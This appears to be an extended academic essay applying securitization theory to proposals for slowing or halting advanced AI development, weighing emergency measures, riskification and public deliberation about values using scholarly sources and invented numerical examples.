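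The same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he was not asking anyone to stop training models. He wanted outside evaluators working permanently inside each company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination between democratic and other governments. He thought that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well, but his plan sets no date for the slower pace to end.

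Amodei's plan also has two referent objects. The slowdown is meant to protect everyone, but it must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, so he supports limits on China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably ask which of the two comes first. According to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly.

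In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) moved further towards ordinary regulation. He argued that the danger of building AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and inspect their systems and on whether someone can make them hold a model back, so it is not a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice. This view closely matches the definition of riskification. He proposed principles for legislation, which thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes as a minimum of five elements, and opposed any broad federal law that would override state laws. thezvi doubts that good engineering and moderate caution are enough, and thinks Anthropic's standard of good practice still falls well short.

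The United Nations has debated AI both as a security matter and as an ordinary political one. In September 2025, speakers at a Security Council debate warned that the misuse of AI as a weapon could threaten humanity's existence, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. The next day the General Assembly debated social, economic and scientific questions about AI but left out military ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. On 23 September 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, briefed the Security Council, according to the Associated Press's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* The council can order measures that bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. The audience that would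 have to accept an extraordinary measure is therefore much the same group of great powers that failed to agree in 1946.

Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had proposed a different remedy two weeks earlier. He told the Human Rights Council that he shared the industry's fear of an existential risk, and asked countries to agree on red lines that AI must never cross, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). GDN Online quotes his demand for "cast-iron guarantees" but notes that he did not explain what the risks were. A red line needs no exit condition because it is meant to be a permanent rule about what people may do with a technology, like the Biological Weapons Convention's ban on certain purposes. It can leave the rest of the field in normal politics if people can agree where the line is.

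### How a halt would end

The *Statement on Superintelligence* would lift its prohibition only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The next month MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a much more detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances until AI development could go ahead without risking extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse by malicious actors. People could keep using safe existing AI systems.

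The draft sets a ceiling of 10^24 operations for training an AI system, about a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate for GPT-4. Governments would track AI chips and put any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips under monitoring. They would also outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This research ban is the most far-reaching rule, but without it a fixed ceiling on computing power would not keep limiting what AI systems can do. If, for example, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then after five years a training run at the ceiling could achieve what had once required 32 times as much, which is more than the estimate for GPT-4. Governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling or stop people from finding better methods.

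| | *Statement on Superintelligence* | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Development of superintelligence | Large training runs and research leading towards superintelligence |
| What must come first | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and public buy-in | Development without risk of extinction, instability or misuse |
| Who decides | Not specified | The member governments |
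| Does it lapse by default? | No | No |
| Provision for value deliberation | Only if public buy-in involves it | None |

The *Statement on Superintelligence* makes scientific agreement and public support necessary for ending the ban, but it gives nobody a duty to end the ban once both exist. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had a similar gap. It barred the exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place, but it did not require Congress to make that declaration once they were.

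The consensus condition sensibly requires the people who build a dangerous technology to first convince those who understand it. But someone has to choose the scientists and decide how many dissenters a broad consensus can include. It is unclear whether employees of AI companies would count, since they know the most about the systems and have the most to gain. The evidence is also hard to get. The biologists of the 1970s could feed altered bacteria to mice, but a ban on superintelligence rules out testing superintelligence itself, so researchers would have to argue from weaker systems. Google DeepMind's Xerxes, who signed the employees' letter, said that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

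Public buy-in would give ordinary people a say that they did not have over the hydrogen bomb. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* criticizes companies for pursuing superintelligence without broad public consent, but does not specify which public must consent or whether it would do so through polls, referendums or votes in parliament. The 2015 summit on gene editing left the same questions open when it asked for societal consensus. Buy-in also does not require value deliberation. People might accept superintelligence because they expect it to cure cancer, without having discussed who should control it or what else it should do.

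The MIRI draft is clearer about who decides when the halt ends, but its standard is in some ways harder to meet. Scientists might one day show that a superintelligent system would obey its instructions, but not that it would leave the balance of power undisturbed or that no criminal would ever misuse it. Taken literally, the three conditions could keep the halt in place long after the technical problem was solved. Most of the draft's provisions are for checking that states comply, and even perfect compliance would not show whether superintelligence had become safe to build.

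Neither halt has a sunset clause that would end it by default, which is probably right if the warnings are correct. Congress can restore a surveillance power a week after letting it expire by mistake, but if a ban on superintelligence expired by mistake, there might be nobody left to restore it. A fixed end date would also reward any government that waited for it. But a halt without a deadline needs some other occasion on which its supporters must defend it, such as a published review every two years that ends in a recorded vote. The statement provides for no such occasion. Neither plan names anyone to organize a debate about values during the halt, although the halt would give humanity some of the time that Ord wants for the long reflection.

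### Speaking for humanity

In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) tried to work out what security policy would look like if its main purpose were to protect the human species. He starts from human-made existential threats, which could at the least bring down civilization and at worst cause extinction, and finds the existing frameworks inadequate for them. National security protects a state, and could make such threats worse when states arm themselves against each other. Human security, which became popular at the UN in the 1990s, protects individuals from harms such as hunger and violence, but also has serious limitations for dangers on this scale. Existential security would make humankind the referent object.

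Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears as the first scholar of existential risk to work out what "security" meant in that field. He kept the Copenhagen School's structure but replaced the state with humanity, assuming that the logic of security would stay the same. Hobson and Corry doubt that it would. Wæver had modelled securitization on the national security institutions that developed in the 1940s and during the Cold War, which assumed a sovereign who could declare an exception. Anyone who applies the model to the whole planet may bring in the idea of a world state without arguing for one.

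The most immediate problem is who would speak for humanity. No institution represents the species, so whoever claims to do so will come from a particular country and have particular interests. Hobson and Corry point out that people have often drawn the boundary of humanity to exclude others, whom they called savages, and that states have fought wars in the name of civilization. Referring to a single threatened "we" also hides large differences in who creates extreme risks and who is most exposed to them. Hobson and Corry fear that existential security would become "the practices of a global security elite", working through the existing hierarchy of states.

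The campaigns about AI give some support to the objection that those who claim to speak for humanity are partial. Two American company heads briefed the Security Council on a danger that their own companies were helping to create. Under the MIRI draft, a small country that wanted its own large data centre would be subject to limits negotiated mainly in Washington and Beijing. But a partial speaker can still be right about the danger, and if nobody may speak for humanity, national governments will keep deciding alone. The objection therefore seems to be more an argument for giving smaller countries votes and the right to inspect the inspectors than an argument against restraint.

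Hobson and Corry also object to combining the broad scope of risk with emergency powers. Riskification alone is usually milder than emergency rule. But while a government can tell when a specific threat has gone, risks are conditions that might allow harm in the future, and those are everywhere. If governments may use exceptional measures against whatever might contribute to a catastrophe, they will always find something else to secure. Hobson and Corry call the result a politics of "total risk-security".

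Hobson and Corry's example is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if a future invention made mass destruction easy. He argued that civilization might then survive only with strong global governance and preventive policing based on constant surveillance of everybody. He presented this as what follows if the hypothesis is true, and discussed how a despot could abuse such a system. Hobson and Corry still see the paper as a sign of where uncritical talk of security leads.

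Controls on AI could expand in the same way. A government might begin by restricting the largest training runs, then smaller ones because algorithms had improved, then the research that improves algorithms, and then conversations between people who know how to do that research, with each step following sensibly from the last. The MIRI draft already includes restrictions on research, and the arithmetic behind them is hard to dismiss. So Hobson and Corry have identified a real drawback, but they have not shown that a narrower halt would work. If the agreement limited what inspectors may look at from the start, governments would at least have to argue for each extension in public.

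### Cremer and Kemp on who should judge

Deciding whether an AI risk is worth taking requires more than technical knowledge, because people disagree about what would count as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued in *Democratising Risk* that the study of existential risk had built one contested view of catastrophe into its definitions. Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe to include any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". By that definition, if people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology, that would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

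Cremer and Kemp traced this to what they call the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism, the view that moving beyond present human biology is valuable; total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being; and strong longtermism, the view that the far future should be given overwhelming weight. Few people hold all three. In a survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association surveyed in 2007, 90% were men. The field's main centres were in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money came from billionaires.

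Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that it is dangerous to give an unusual moral view privileged influence when nobody can be sure it is correct, though they accept that it may be. They call this danger "response risk", the chance that the field recommends actions that harm humanity on balance. They want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might go extinct from ethical claims about which futures are best, and to state their moral assumptions openly. They also want surveys and deliberative processes that let a wider range of people decide which risks are worth taking.

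Defenders of the field can reply that the case for preventing extinction does not depend on techno-utopian ethics. Ord offers reasons based on duties to past generations and the virtues of a civilization, as well as on future well-being. Cremer and Kemp grant that such reasons explain why people with different moral views should care about extinction, but deny that these reasons support strong longtermism.

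In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley accept that democratic governments cannot base policy on strong longtermism, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. But they argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, and that longtermists should ask governments for no more than roughly that amount. In round numbers, American agencies value preventing one death at $10 million, so reducing by a tenth of a percentage point the chance that all 340 million Americans die would be worth about $3.4 trillion (340 million × $10 million × 0.001).

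This reply is important because it keeps extinction within normal politics, as one harm that people weigh against others. A government could spend heavily on AI safety and still debate every item. But weighing extinction this way requires an estimate of its probability, and for AI the estimates come mostly from the small community that Cremer and Kemp criticize. Experts who disagree by a factor of ten about the danger will disagree by the same factor about how much to spend, and citizens would still have to judge whose estimate to believe.

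The *Statement on Superintelligence* partly meets Cremer and Kemp's demand, since it would give the public a veto over resuming development. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the statement, began with $10 million from Elon Musk, and Cremer and Kemp cite it as an example of the field's dependence on rich donors.

### Who is listening

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested how compelling the American public finds different warnings about AI. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people online using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Each message was shown about 3,500 times in total.

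Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, while respondents more often chose inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, with existential risk scoring lowest overall. Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as the weakest theme in every demographic group, but their own breakdown ranks it last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

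The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond less to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the test did not compare them. Respondents also had to rank the messages against each other, so a theme can come last even if most of them find it fairly convincing. The test measured which message people thought would move them, not whether anyone later signed a petition. Because the researchers work for campaign groups that want to mobilize the public, they had a reason to find out what works, but independent replication is also desirable.

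Other polling suggests that many people worry about losing control of AI without treating it as a priority. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% say they are concerned about such scenarios, yet in a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the Future of Life Institute's polling found that 64% agreed with its call for a prohibition and 5% supported the status quo. These results are compatible because agreeing with a pollster requires no sacrifice. Officials risk little by ignoring a belief that changes few votes.

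If campaigners take the researchers' advice and talk about jobs and children, AI may become a bigger political issue without being securitized. Parents who want safer chatbots will ask for age limits and liability, which legislatures can debate and amend in the usual way. That would keep discussion open, but majority support for age limits would not imply majority support for stopping superintelligence. The weapons theme worked best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so campaigners who prioritized reaching the party in power in 2026 might talk about weapons and enemies, which would strengthen national securitization.

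The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are a different kind of audience, because the companies depend on their work. According to a count that thezvi reproduces, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, the first-day signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These shares are small, but the signatories include several chief scientists and founders. In Eastern Europe in 1989, the decisive change came when people close to power stopped following orders. AI researchers could in principle slow the race by refusing to take part in it, but the signatories asked Washington to act first, and most of them went on building the systems they had warned about.

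## Whether emergency treatment closes off deliberation about values

If governments halted advanced AI as an emergency measure, the debate about what AI should be for might come too late or not at all. This worry rests partly on definitions but mostly on claims about how governments behave.

### The argument in premises

1. The audience that matters, mainly the governments of the great powers, accepts advanced AI as a threat to survival. (Empirical)
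2. Those governments respond with extraordinary measures, such as secret research programmes or bans without debate. (Empirical)
3. The measures restrict open argument about AI for as long as they last. (Conceptual under some definitions of securitization, empirical under others)
4. Value deliberation is open public argument about ends, so restrictions on argument about AI prevent it. (Conceptual)
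5. The measures last until people have made the irreversible choices that deliberation should have informed. (Empirical)
6. Without emergency treatment, people would have been more likely to deliberate in time. (Empirical, but about a world that nobody will observe)

The conclusion is that treating AI as an existential emergency makes humanity less likely to deliberate about its values while doing so can still make a difference.

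Premises 1 and 2 are separate because people can accept a warning without acting on it. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Rita Floyd, a security scholar at the University of Birmingham, calls this rhetorical securitization, in which somebody describes a threat and the audience agrees, mostly tacitly. Full securitization also requires a relevant change in behaviour. Most warnings about AI have not gone beyond rhetoric. But Floyd thinks the response to COVID-19 shows that governments also fully securitize threats nobody intends, so an AI accident could lead to full securitization.

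Premise 6 is easy to overlook. Deliberation might be just as unlikely without emergency rule, in which case the emergency would not be the cause.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, and serve only to show how the argument works.

| | Chance that humanity survives | Chance of deliberation if it survives | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without emergency treatment | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
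| With emergency treatment | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.135 |

Emergency treatment halves the risk of extinction, from 0.20 to 0.10, but it also halves the chance that survivors deliberate about values, from 0.30 to 0.15. The chance of both survival and deliberation falls from 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 to 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135, so a planner who cared only about achieving both would reject emergency treatment.

Emergency treatment would break even if 0.90 × d = 0.24, where d is the chance of deliberation under that treatment, which gives d ≈ 0.27. It could reduce the chance of deliberation only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.27, before it did more harm than good by this measure. Even certain survival would not make up for a fall to 0.15, since 1.00 × 0.15 is still below 0.24.

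This result depends heavily on the assumption that humanity would probably survive anyway. Some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilization above 90%. If the chance of survival is 0.10 without emergency treatment and 0.50 with it, and the chances of deliberation are as before, then emergency treatment raises the chance of both survival and deliberation from 0.03 to 0.075. It is then the better choice even for someone who cares only about deliberation. People who agree about politics may therefore disagree about emergency powers for AI because they estimate the danger differently.

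The calculation also gives no value to survival without deliberation, an assumption few people would accept. Let survival with deliberation be worth 1 and survival without it be worth v. The expected value is then 0.24 + 0.56v without the emergency and 0.135 + 0.765v with it, so anyone who puts v above about 0.51 should prefer the emergency. If survival without deliberation meant ordinary life with unsettled questions, v would be close to 1, but if it meant that a few officials had fixed humanity's values for good, v could be close to zero or even negative.

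### Whether emergencies last because the dangers do

Premise 5 relies on emergency measures often outlasting the alarm that produced them. But the most serious threats may both attract emergency treatment and last longest, so the treatment may not cause the measures to persist.

Another invented example shows how misleading the pattern could be. Of ten threats, five last 50 years and five last 5 years, whatever governments do. Governments treat four of the long ones and one of the short ones as emergencies. Those five last 41 years on average, and the other five last 14. A researcher who compared the averages might conclude that emergency treatment prolongs threats by 27 years, when it has no effect.

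A better comparison would hold the danger constant and vary the treatment, but such cases are rare. The next best evidence is about how measures come to last. In a 2022 symposium on Floyd's work, the legal scholar Fiona de Londras gives an example from counter-terrorism: Resolution 1373, which the UN Security Council adopted 17 days after the attacks of September 2001. It obliged every member state to change its criminal law to stop the financing of terrorism, and set up a committee to monitor compliance. Later resolutions required states to collect data on airline passengers and build biometric databases. Some of the new offices have mandates with time limits, but the council always renews them.

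De Londras stresses that the council never meant most of these duties to be temporary. It made the duties in Resolution 1373 permanent within three weeks of the attacks, before anyone could have known how long the danger would last, so the persistence of terrorism can't fully explain why those duties have lasted. She sees "no turning back". Floyd, looking at the same evidence, thinks ending these arrangements would be politically hard, because so many institutions depend on the money, but not impossible.

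The objection still applies to AI. If AI is as dangerous as people warn, it will probably stay dangerous for a long time, and even a calm and open government would keep controls on it for decades. Long-lasting controls would not, then, show that emergency treatment had done harm. Critics would need to show that governments kept secrecy and limits on debate for longer than the danger required.

### Deliberating during an emergency

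The nine residents of Cambridge and the eight atomic advisers of 1949 argued about principles during an emergency or near-emergency, so Premise 3 doesn't always hold. Scholars disagree about whether securitization inherently restricts debate.

In the symposium, Paul Roe separates how governments make security policy from what results. He reads Wæver as concerned mainly with the process, in which securitization replaces the debate and deliberation of normal politics with "silence and speed". On this view premise 3 is true by definition. Floyd instead defines securitization by its measures, meaning conduct that most reasonable people would ordinarily find unacceptable because of the harm it does or risks. In her account the executive does not stand above the law, and a parliament usually passes the emergency powers. Roe objects that a parliament can deliberate slowly and still approve something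 terrible, so harmful measures do not distinguish securitization from ordinary politics. Floyd replies that ordinary politics lacks the claim about a threat, and that the transfer of power to a small elite is itself an outcome of securitization.

Others reject the division altogether. *'Securitization' revisited* quotes a definition by Thierry Balzacq in which the audience comes to see a threat as so unprecedented that it needs a "customised policy" immediately, whether or not anyone breaks the normal rules.

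The argument has to use one definition of securitization throughout. If securitization means rule by silence and speed, premise 3 holds, but the argument doesn't cover a ban on superintelligence that a parliament debated for a year. If it means exceptional measures, the argument may cover the ban, but a critic still has to show that the ban closed off debate. Using the first meaning to establish the harm and the second to find examples doesn't show that the examples involve that harm.

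The criminologist Ian Loader defends on practical grounds the claim that emergencies discourage debate about values. He compares securitization with moral panic, an episode of exaggerated public alarm over crime or deviance. In both, people feel that delay will be harmful, so they have little patience for slow ethical inquiry. Floyd's counterexample is that in Britain a fortnight passed between Boris Johnson telling people with symptoms to stay at home for seven days and the lockdown becoming law. A fortnight is enough time to compare a few policies, but far too short for a country to discuss what it wants from powerful AI. An emergency over AI, however, would probably last for years, long after the panic of its first weeks had faded.

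Restrictions also differ in what they prevent people from discussing. A government could classify model weights and the methods for training dangerous systems while citizens argued freely about whether machines should judge criminal cases or raise children, so Premise 4 is too strong as it stands. Secrecy does the most damage when it hides what AI systems can do or what officials intend to use them for, because people cannot judge an end if they do not know anyone is pursuing it.

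### What AI would return to

Premise 6 assumes that people would deliberate about AI's values if nobody declared an emergency. The Copenhagen School distinguishes issues that are securitized, politicized, or neither. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* quotes the School's definition of the last group, which covers an issue when "the state does not deal with it" and nobody makes it a matter of public debate and decision. Many questions about the purpose of AI systems currently belong to this group. Legislatures argue about AI's safety, liability rules and effect on jobs, but private companies largely decide which instructions a model will refuse and which moral views it will express.

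AI companies have sometimes asked the public what principles their models should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit partner invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. But Anthropic chose the question and had no obligation to use the answer in its products, and nobody outside the company could vote to remove the people who wrote the final rules.

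If this is the baseline, a 0.30 chance of deliberation may be generous. Suppose it were 0.15 with or without the emergency. The chance of both survival and deliberation would then be 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12 without emergency treatment and 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135 with it, so emergency treatment would be slightly better. It might even improve the chance of deliberation, since a minister who takes control of AI has to answer questions in parliament that a chief executive can decline. However, a single government project could impose one set of values on everyone, which several competing companies are unlikely to do.

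Loader's main criticism of Floyd is that she concentrates on limiting emergencies and almost entirely neglects the politics that could make them unnecessary. How often emergencies occur also depends on whether democratic politics can handle people's anxieties and conflicts. This suggests that, before an emergency begins, governments should set up a forum for debating the purposes of AI. The forum would have some value even if no emergency came, and if one did, debate could resume there afterwards.

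### Floyd's conditions for a just emergency

Floyd's book *The Morality of Security* (2019) asks when emergency measures are morally permissible. It adapts the just war tradition, a body of thought about when states may go to war, how they may fight and what they owe afterwards. As Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, summarizes the theory, securitization may begin only if it meets five conditions:

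- There is a real existential threat, meaning a danger with a sufficiently high probability of destroying the referent object or its essential character.
- The referent object deserves protection. Human beings always qualify, but a political order qualifies only if it meets its people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
- The securitizing actor sincerely intends to protect what it claims to protect.
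- The expected good exceeds the expected harm, and only protection from the stated threat counts as good.
- Securitization has a better chance of working than less harmful options.

Three further conditions apply while the emergency lasts. The measures must address only the threat that justified them. They must be effective and aim to do the least harm possible. The people who carry them out must respect a limited set of human rights.

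These conditions would rule out some ways of securitizing AI. An official who warned of human extinction mainly to gain an advantage over China would fail the test of sincerity. A race for dominance would be hard to justify if it endangered people in other countries, because a state must respect outsiders' needs to qualify for protection. In the first invented example, emergency treatment passes the test of success, since 0.90 is better than 0.80. Whether it is proportionate depends on how much weight lost deliberation gets as a harm, and Floyd's theory doesn't supply that weight.

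Meeting the conditions makes securitization permissible but not required. In *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a chapter of her book *The Duty to Secure* (2024), Floyd argues that it becomes a duty only after someone has tried feasible, less harmful options at least once and they have failed. Until then, she gives weight to the actor's freedom to choose a response. Trying the alternatives also produces better evidence than predicting their results, and may reduce the threat enough to make an emergency unnecessary. In *States and the Obligation to Securitize* (2024), Floyd holds that once these conditions are met, a state has an overriding duty to protect the people in its territory.

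Floyd's usual method of testing alternatives is awkward to apply to AI. A government can try company promises first, then licensing, then emergency controls, but only if enough people survive each failure to try the next measure. Floyd allows for rare cases in which the evidence is sufficient without a trial. For example, a government under attack by ballistic missiles does not have to try diplomacy before it shoots them down. Advocates of an immediate halt would say that superintelligence is such a case, but radar can confirm a missile attack, while experts disagree about whether superintelligence poses a comparably immediate threat.

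Baciu (2024), in *The Duty to Secure*, a review of Floyd's book of the same name, asks "justness from which or whose perspective?" and doubts that objective threats can resolve this question when politics is contested. The members of the Security Council, for example, may each hold a different view of what is just. Brown (2025), in *The duty to secure and the Just war*, finds Floyd's work original but thinks her analytical version of just war theory limits its application. Baciu's objection is serious for AI because American and Chinese officials could both apply Floyd's criteria honestly and reach opposite conclusions. Still, the criteria would require them to state which threat they meant and what they had already tried, and others could then check those claims.

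### Ending an emergency when the danger may never be over

Floyd's theory makes starting an emergency optional but ending it obligatory, and it sets three rules for ending one. First, a just securitization must end when officials have neutralized the original threat and any related new ones, and an unjust one must end immediately. Second, officials should ideally announce the end in public and stop both the security language and the measures at once. Third, they should then take restorative steps suited to the case, so that the emergency does not return or provoke a new one.

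Floyd (2019), in *Just Termination of Securitization*, treats desecuritization as a set of actions taken within a limited time, so that people can identify and judge it. To decide who must act, she draws on the philosopher David Miller, who assigns the duty to remedy a bad situation to those connected with it, for instance by having caused it or being able to fix it. For AI, this would include the governments that imposed the measures, and perhaps companies that had benefited from them.

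The timing rule is the hardest to apply, for much the same reason that the MIRI draft's conditions for ending a halt are. Even if engineers proved one superintelligent system safe, a more powerful successor would count as a related new threat. An official who had to wait until every such threat was gone could keep the emergency going indefinitely without breaking the rule.

Floyd's definition of a threat partly answers the question of when an emergency should end. It requires a danger with a "sufficiently high probability", so the emergency should end when the probability falls below that level, even if some danger remains. But she does not give a number, and any number is hard to defend when the danger is extinction. A 1% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and few ministers would want to announce that this risk was low enough to end the emergency.

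It would help to apply her rules to each measure separately. Every measure must be effective and do as little harm as possible, so a government should drop a measure that fails this test even while the threat continues. For instance, it might have to end the secrecy around safety tests once that secrecy no longer protected anyone, but keep limits on computing power. Her theory also supports making the government show that the threat still exists, since no securitization can be just without a real threat. Critics would then not have to prove that the danger had gone, which they could hardly do without access to the evidence.

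Floyd's wish for a public announcement seems to conflict with Hansen's point that people can't leave the language of security by declaring that something is no longer a threat. Both can be right, because a government can close an agency and publish its files on a particular day, but people's habit of discussing AI as a danger will fade more slowly, if at all.

The agencies would remain a problem. For counter-terrorism, Floyd suggests that governments could redirect the institutions to another real threat, so that the institutions no longer needed the old one. This is a deliberate form of replacement, and she doubts that it would be morally justifiable. For example, a body that had policed AI might move on to engineered diseases and keep its methods of secrecy.

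Her restorative steps could include the debate about values that the emergency had postponed, but the three rules don't require it. A government could announce the end of the emergency, repeal the laws, open the archives and compensate the researchers whose work it had stopped without asking anyone what AI should be for.

### Whether desecuritization is always better

The Copenhagen School prefers desecuritization as a long-term goal, but Wæver never made it a universal rule. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* quotes his view that a situation is sometimes so worrying that responsibility will require securitization "in order to block the worst". He thought people must make such choices case by case and answer for them without a general formula. He and Floyd therefore differ even where they would support treating the same issue as an emergency. She offers criteria that anyone can apply in advance,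 and he would worry that an official could use them to avoid personal responsibility.

In a passage that Floyd quotes, Wæver explains that desecuritization works as an ethical strategy by pointing to the "inherently political nature" of calling anything a security issue. This is useful when officials claim that the facts about AI leave them no choice, but it gives no guidance on which choice to make.

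Jef Huysmans argued that the preference for desecuritization was technical and managerial, when it should have been political or ethical. Wæver had recommended desecuritization partly because it would be more "effective" than treating problems as security issues. Hansen defends him by noting that the Danish word *effektiv* can also suggest something that enables people to act, and that he originally wanted to give Eastern European dissidents more room. Hansen's defence of Wæver succeeds, but Huysmans identified a real danger. If an AI emergency ended with every decision being handed to a board of engineers, AI would no longer be treated as a security issue, but the public would have no more say over it.

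Claudia Aradau criticized the theory for rejecting emancipation, the freeing of people from domination, as a goal, and she looks for it outside security altogether. For women trafficked into sex work, she suggested replacing the terms "victims" and "migrants" with "workers", which turns attention to pay, conditions and rights. A similar change for AI would have people discuss who owns the systems and who must live with their decisions, instead of which enemy to stop. That would bring values directly into the discussion, but it would not help much if an uncontrolled system were about to kill people.

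Other scholars deny that security is bad in itself. Roe argued in *Is securitization a negative concept?* (2012) that the debate had accepted a contestable idea of security from Carl Schmitt and treated security practices as if they had a fixed essence. In the symposium he illustrates the alternatives with three responses to a wave of burglaries by disaffected young people. Only the first, in which police arrest the burglars to eliminate the threat, looks much like an emergency measure. In the second, householders manage the threat by installing alarms and fences. In the third, the city opens youth centres that teach skills for decent jobs, which changes the relationship between the young people and their neighbours.

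Loader and the legal theorist Neil Walker go further in *Civilizing Security* (2007), which treats security as a public good that people can provide and enjoy only together. Protection from extinction is an unusually clear case, because no household can buy it privately and nobody can be excluded from it. People who feel safe may deliberate better, with less fear of each other and more patience for long arguments. As Floyd describes the book, Loader and Walker want to make security more democratic through wide public deliberation about security measures.

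If they are right, security and deliberation need not compete as they do in the invented table. But a public good still needs a provider, usually a state with police, spies and secrets. Floyd thinks COVID-19 unsettled the belief that desecuritization is morally superior, because the number of deaths and the success of lockdowns suggest that securitization is sometimes permissible or even required. That seems right as an argument against always preferring desecuritization. It applies less to AI, because there is not yet a death toll or evidence that emergency measures reduce it.

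### Whether riskification avoids the problem

Riskification seems to offer governments a way to control AI through precaution without suspending debate. Roe places risk under the logic of management, because people can't simply remove a danger when they don't know where or when it will arise. He cites Switzerland, which planned to mobilize masses of reservists so that an invader would suffer heavy losses. The plan didn't require a particular enemy or a declaration of emergency.

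It also had no natural end, since another invasion is always possible, and the same would be true of precautions against dangerous AI. This is Hobson and Corry's worry about "total risk-security". Management can also use the methods of war. Roe observes that the justifications for invading Iraq in 2003 included both the threat from Saddam Hussein and the less definite risk that weapons might pass from Iraq to terrorists.

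Security policies that fall short of emergency measures also challenge the Copenhagen School, which counts securitization as successful only when extraordinary measures follow (Floyd 2015, *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*). De Londras shows that most of the duties the Security Council imposed after 2001 look like routine law but still restricted debate within countries, because a government could tell its parliament that the UN had already decided. A treaty on AI could have the same effect if diplomats settled the limits on research before legislators could vote on them.

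Floyd accepts that such measures need an ethical theory of their own. She expects it to put more emphasis on fair procedures and public consent, and less on repairing damage afterwards, because managing a risk usually does less harm than treating it as an emergency.

In the invented example, suppose that precaution raised the chance of survival from 0.80 to 0.85, half as much as emergency treatment did. Precaution would then beat doing nothing only if the chance of deliberation stayed above 0.24 / 0.85, or about 0.28. That chance could fall only a little, but precaution is more likely than emergency treatment to keep the loss that small because it doesn't depend on silence.

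Riskification therefore removes one cause of the problem, the restriction of debate, but not the other, the lack of an end. How much that matters depends on how the risk is managed. A licensing board for large training runs might operate for a century, but citizens could debate throughout what the licensed systems should do if the board published its evidence and legislators could change its rules. If it instead kept its evidence secret and answered only to other governments, public debate would be limited much as it is in an emergency, and citizens would have no declared emergency that they could demand be ended.
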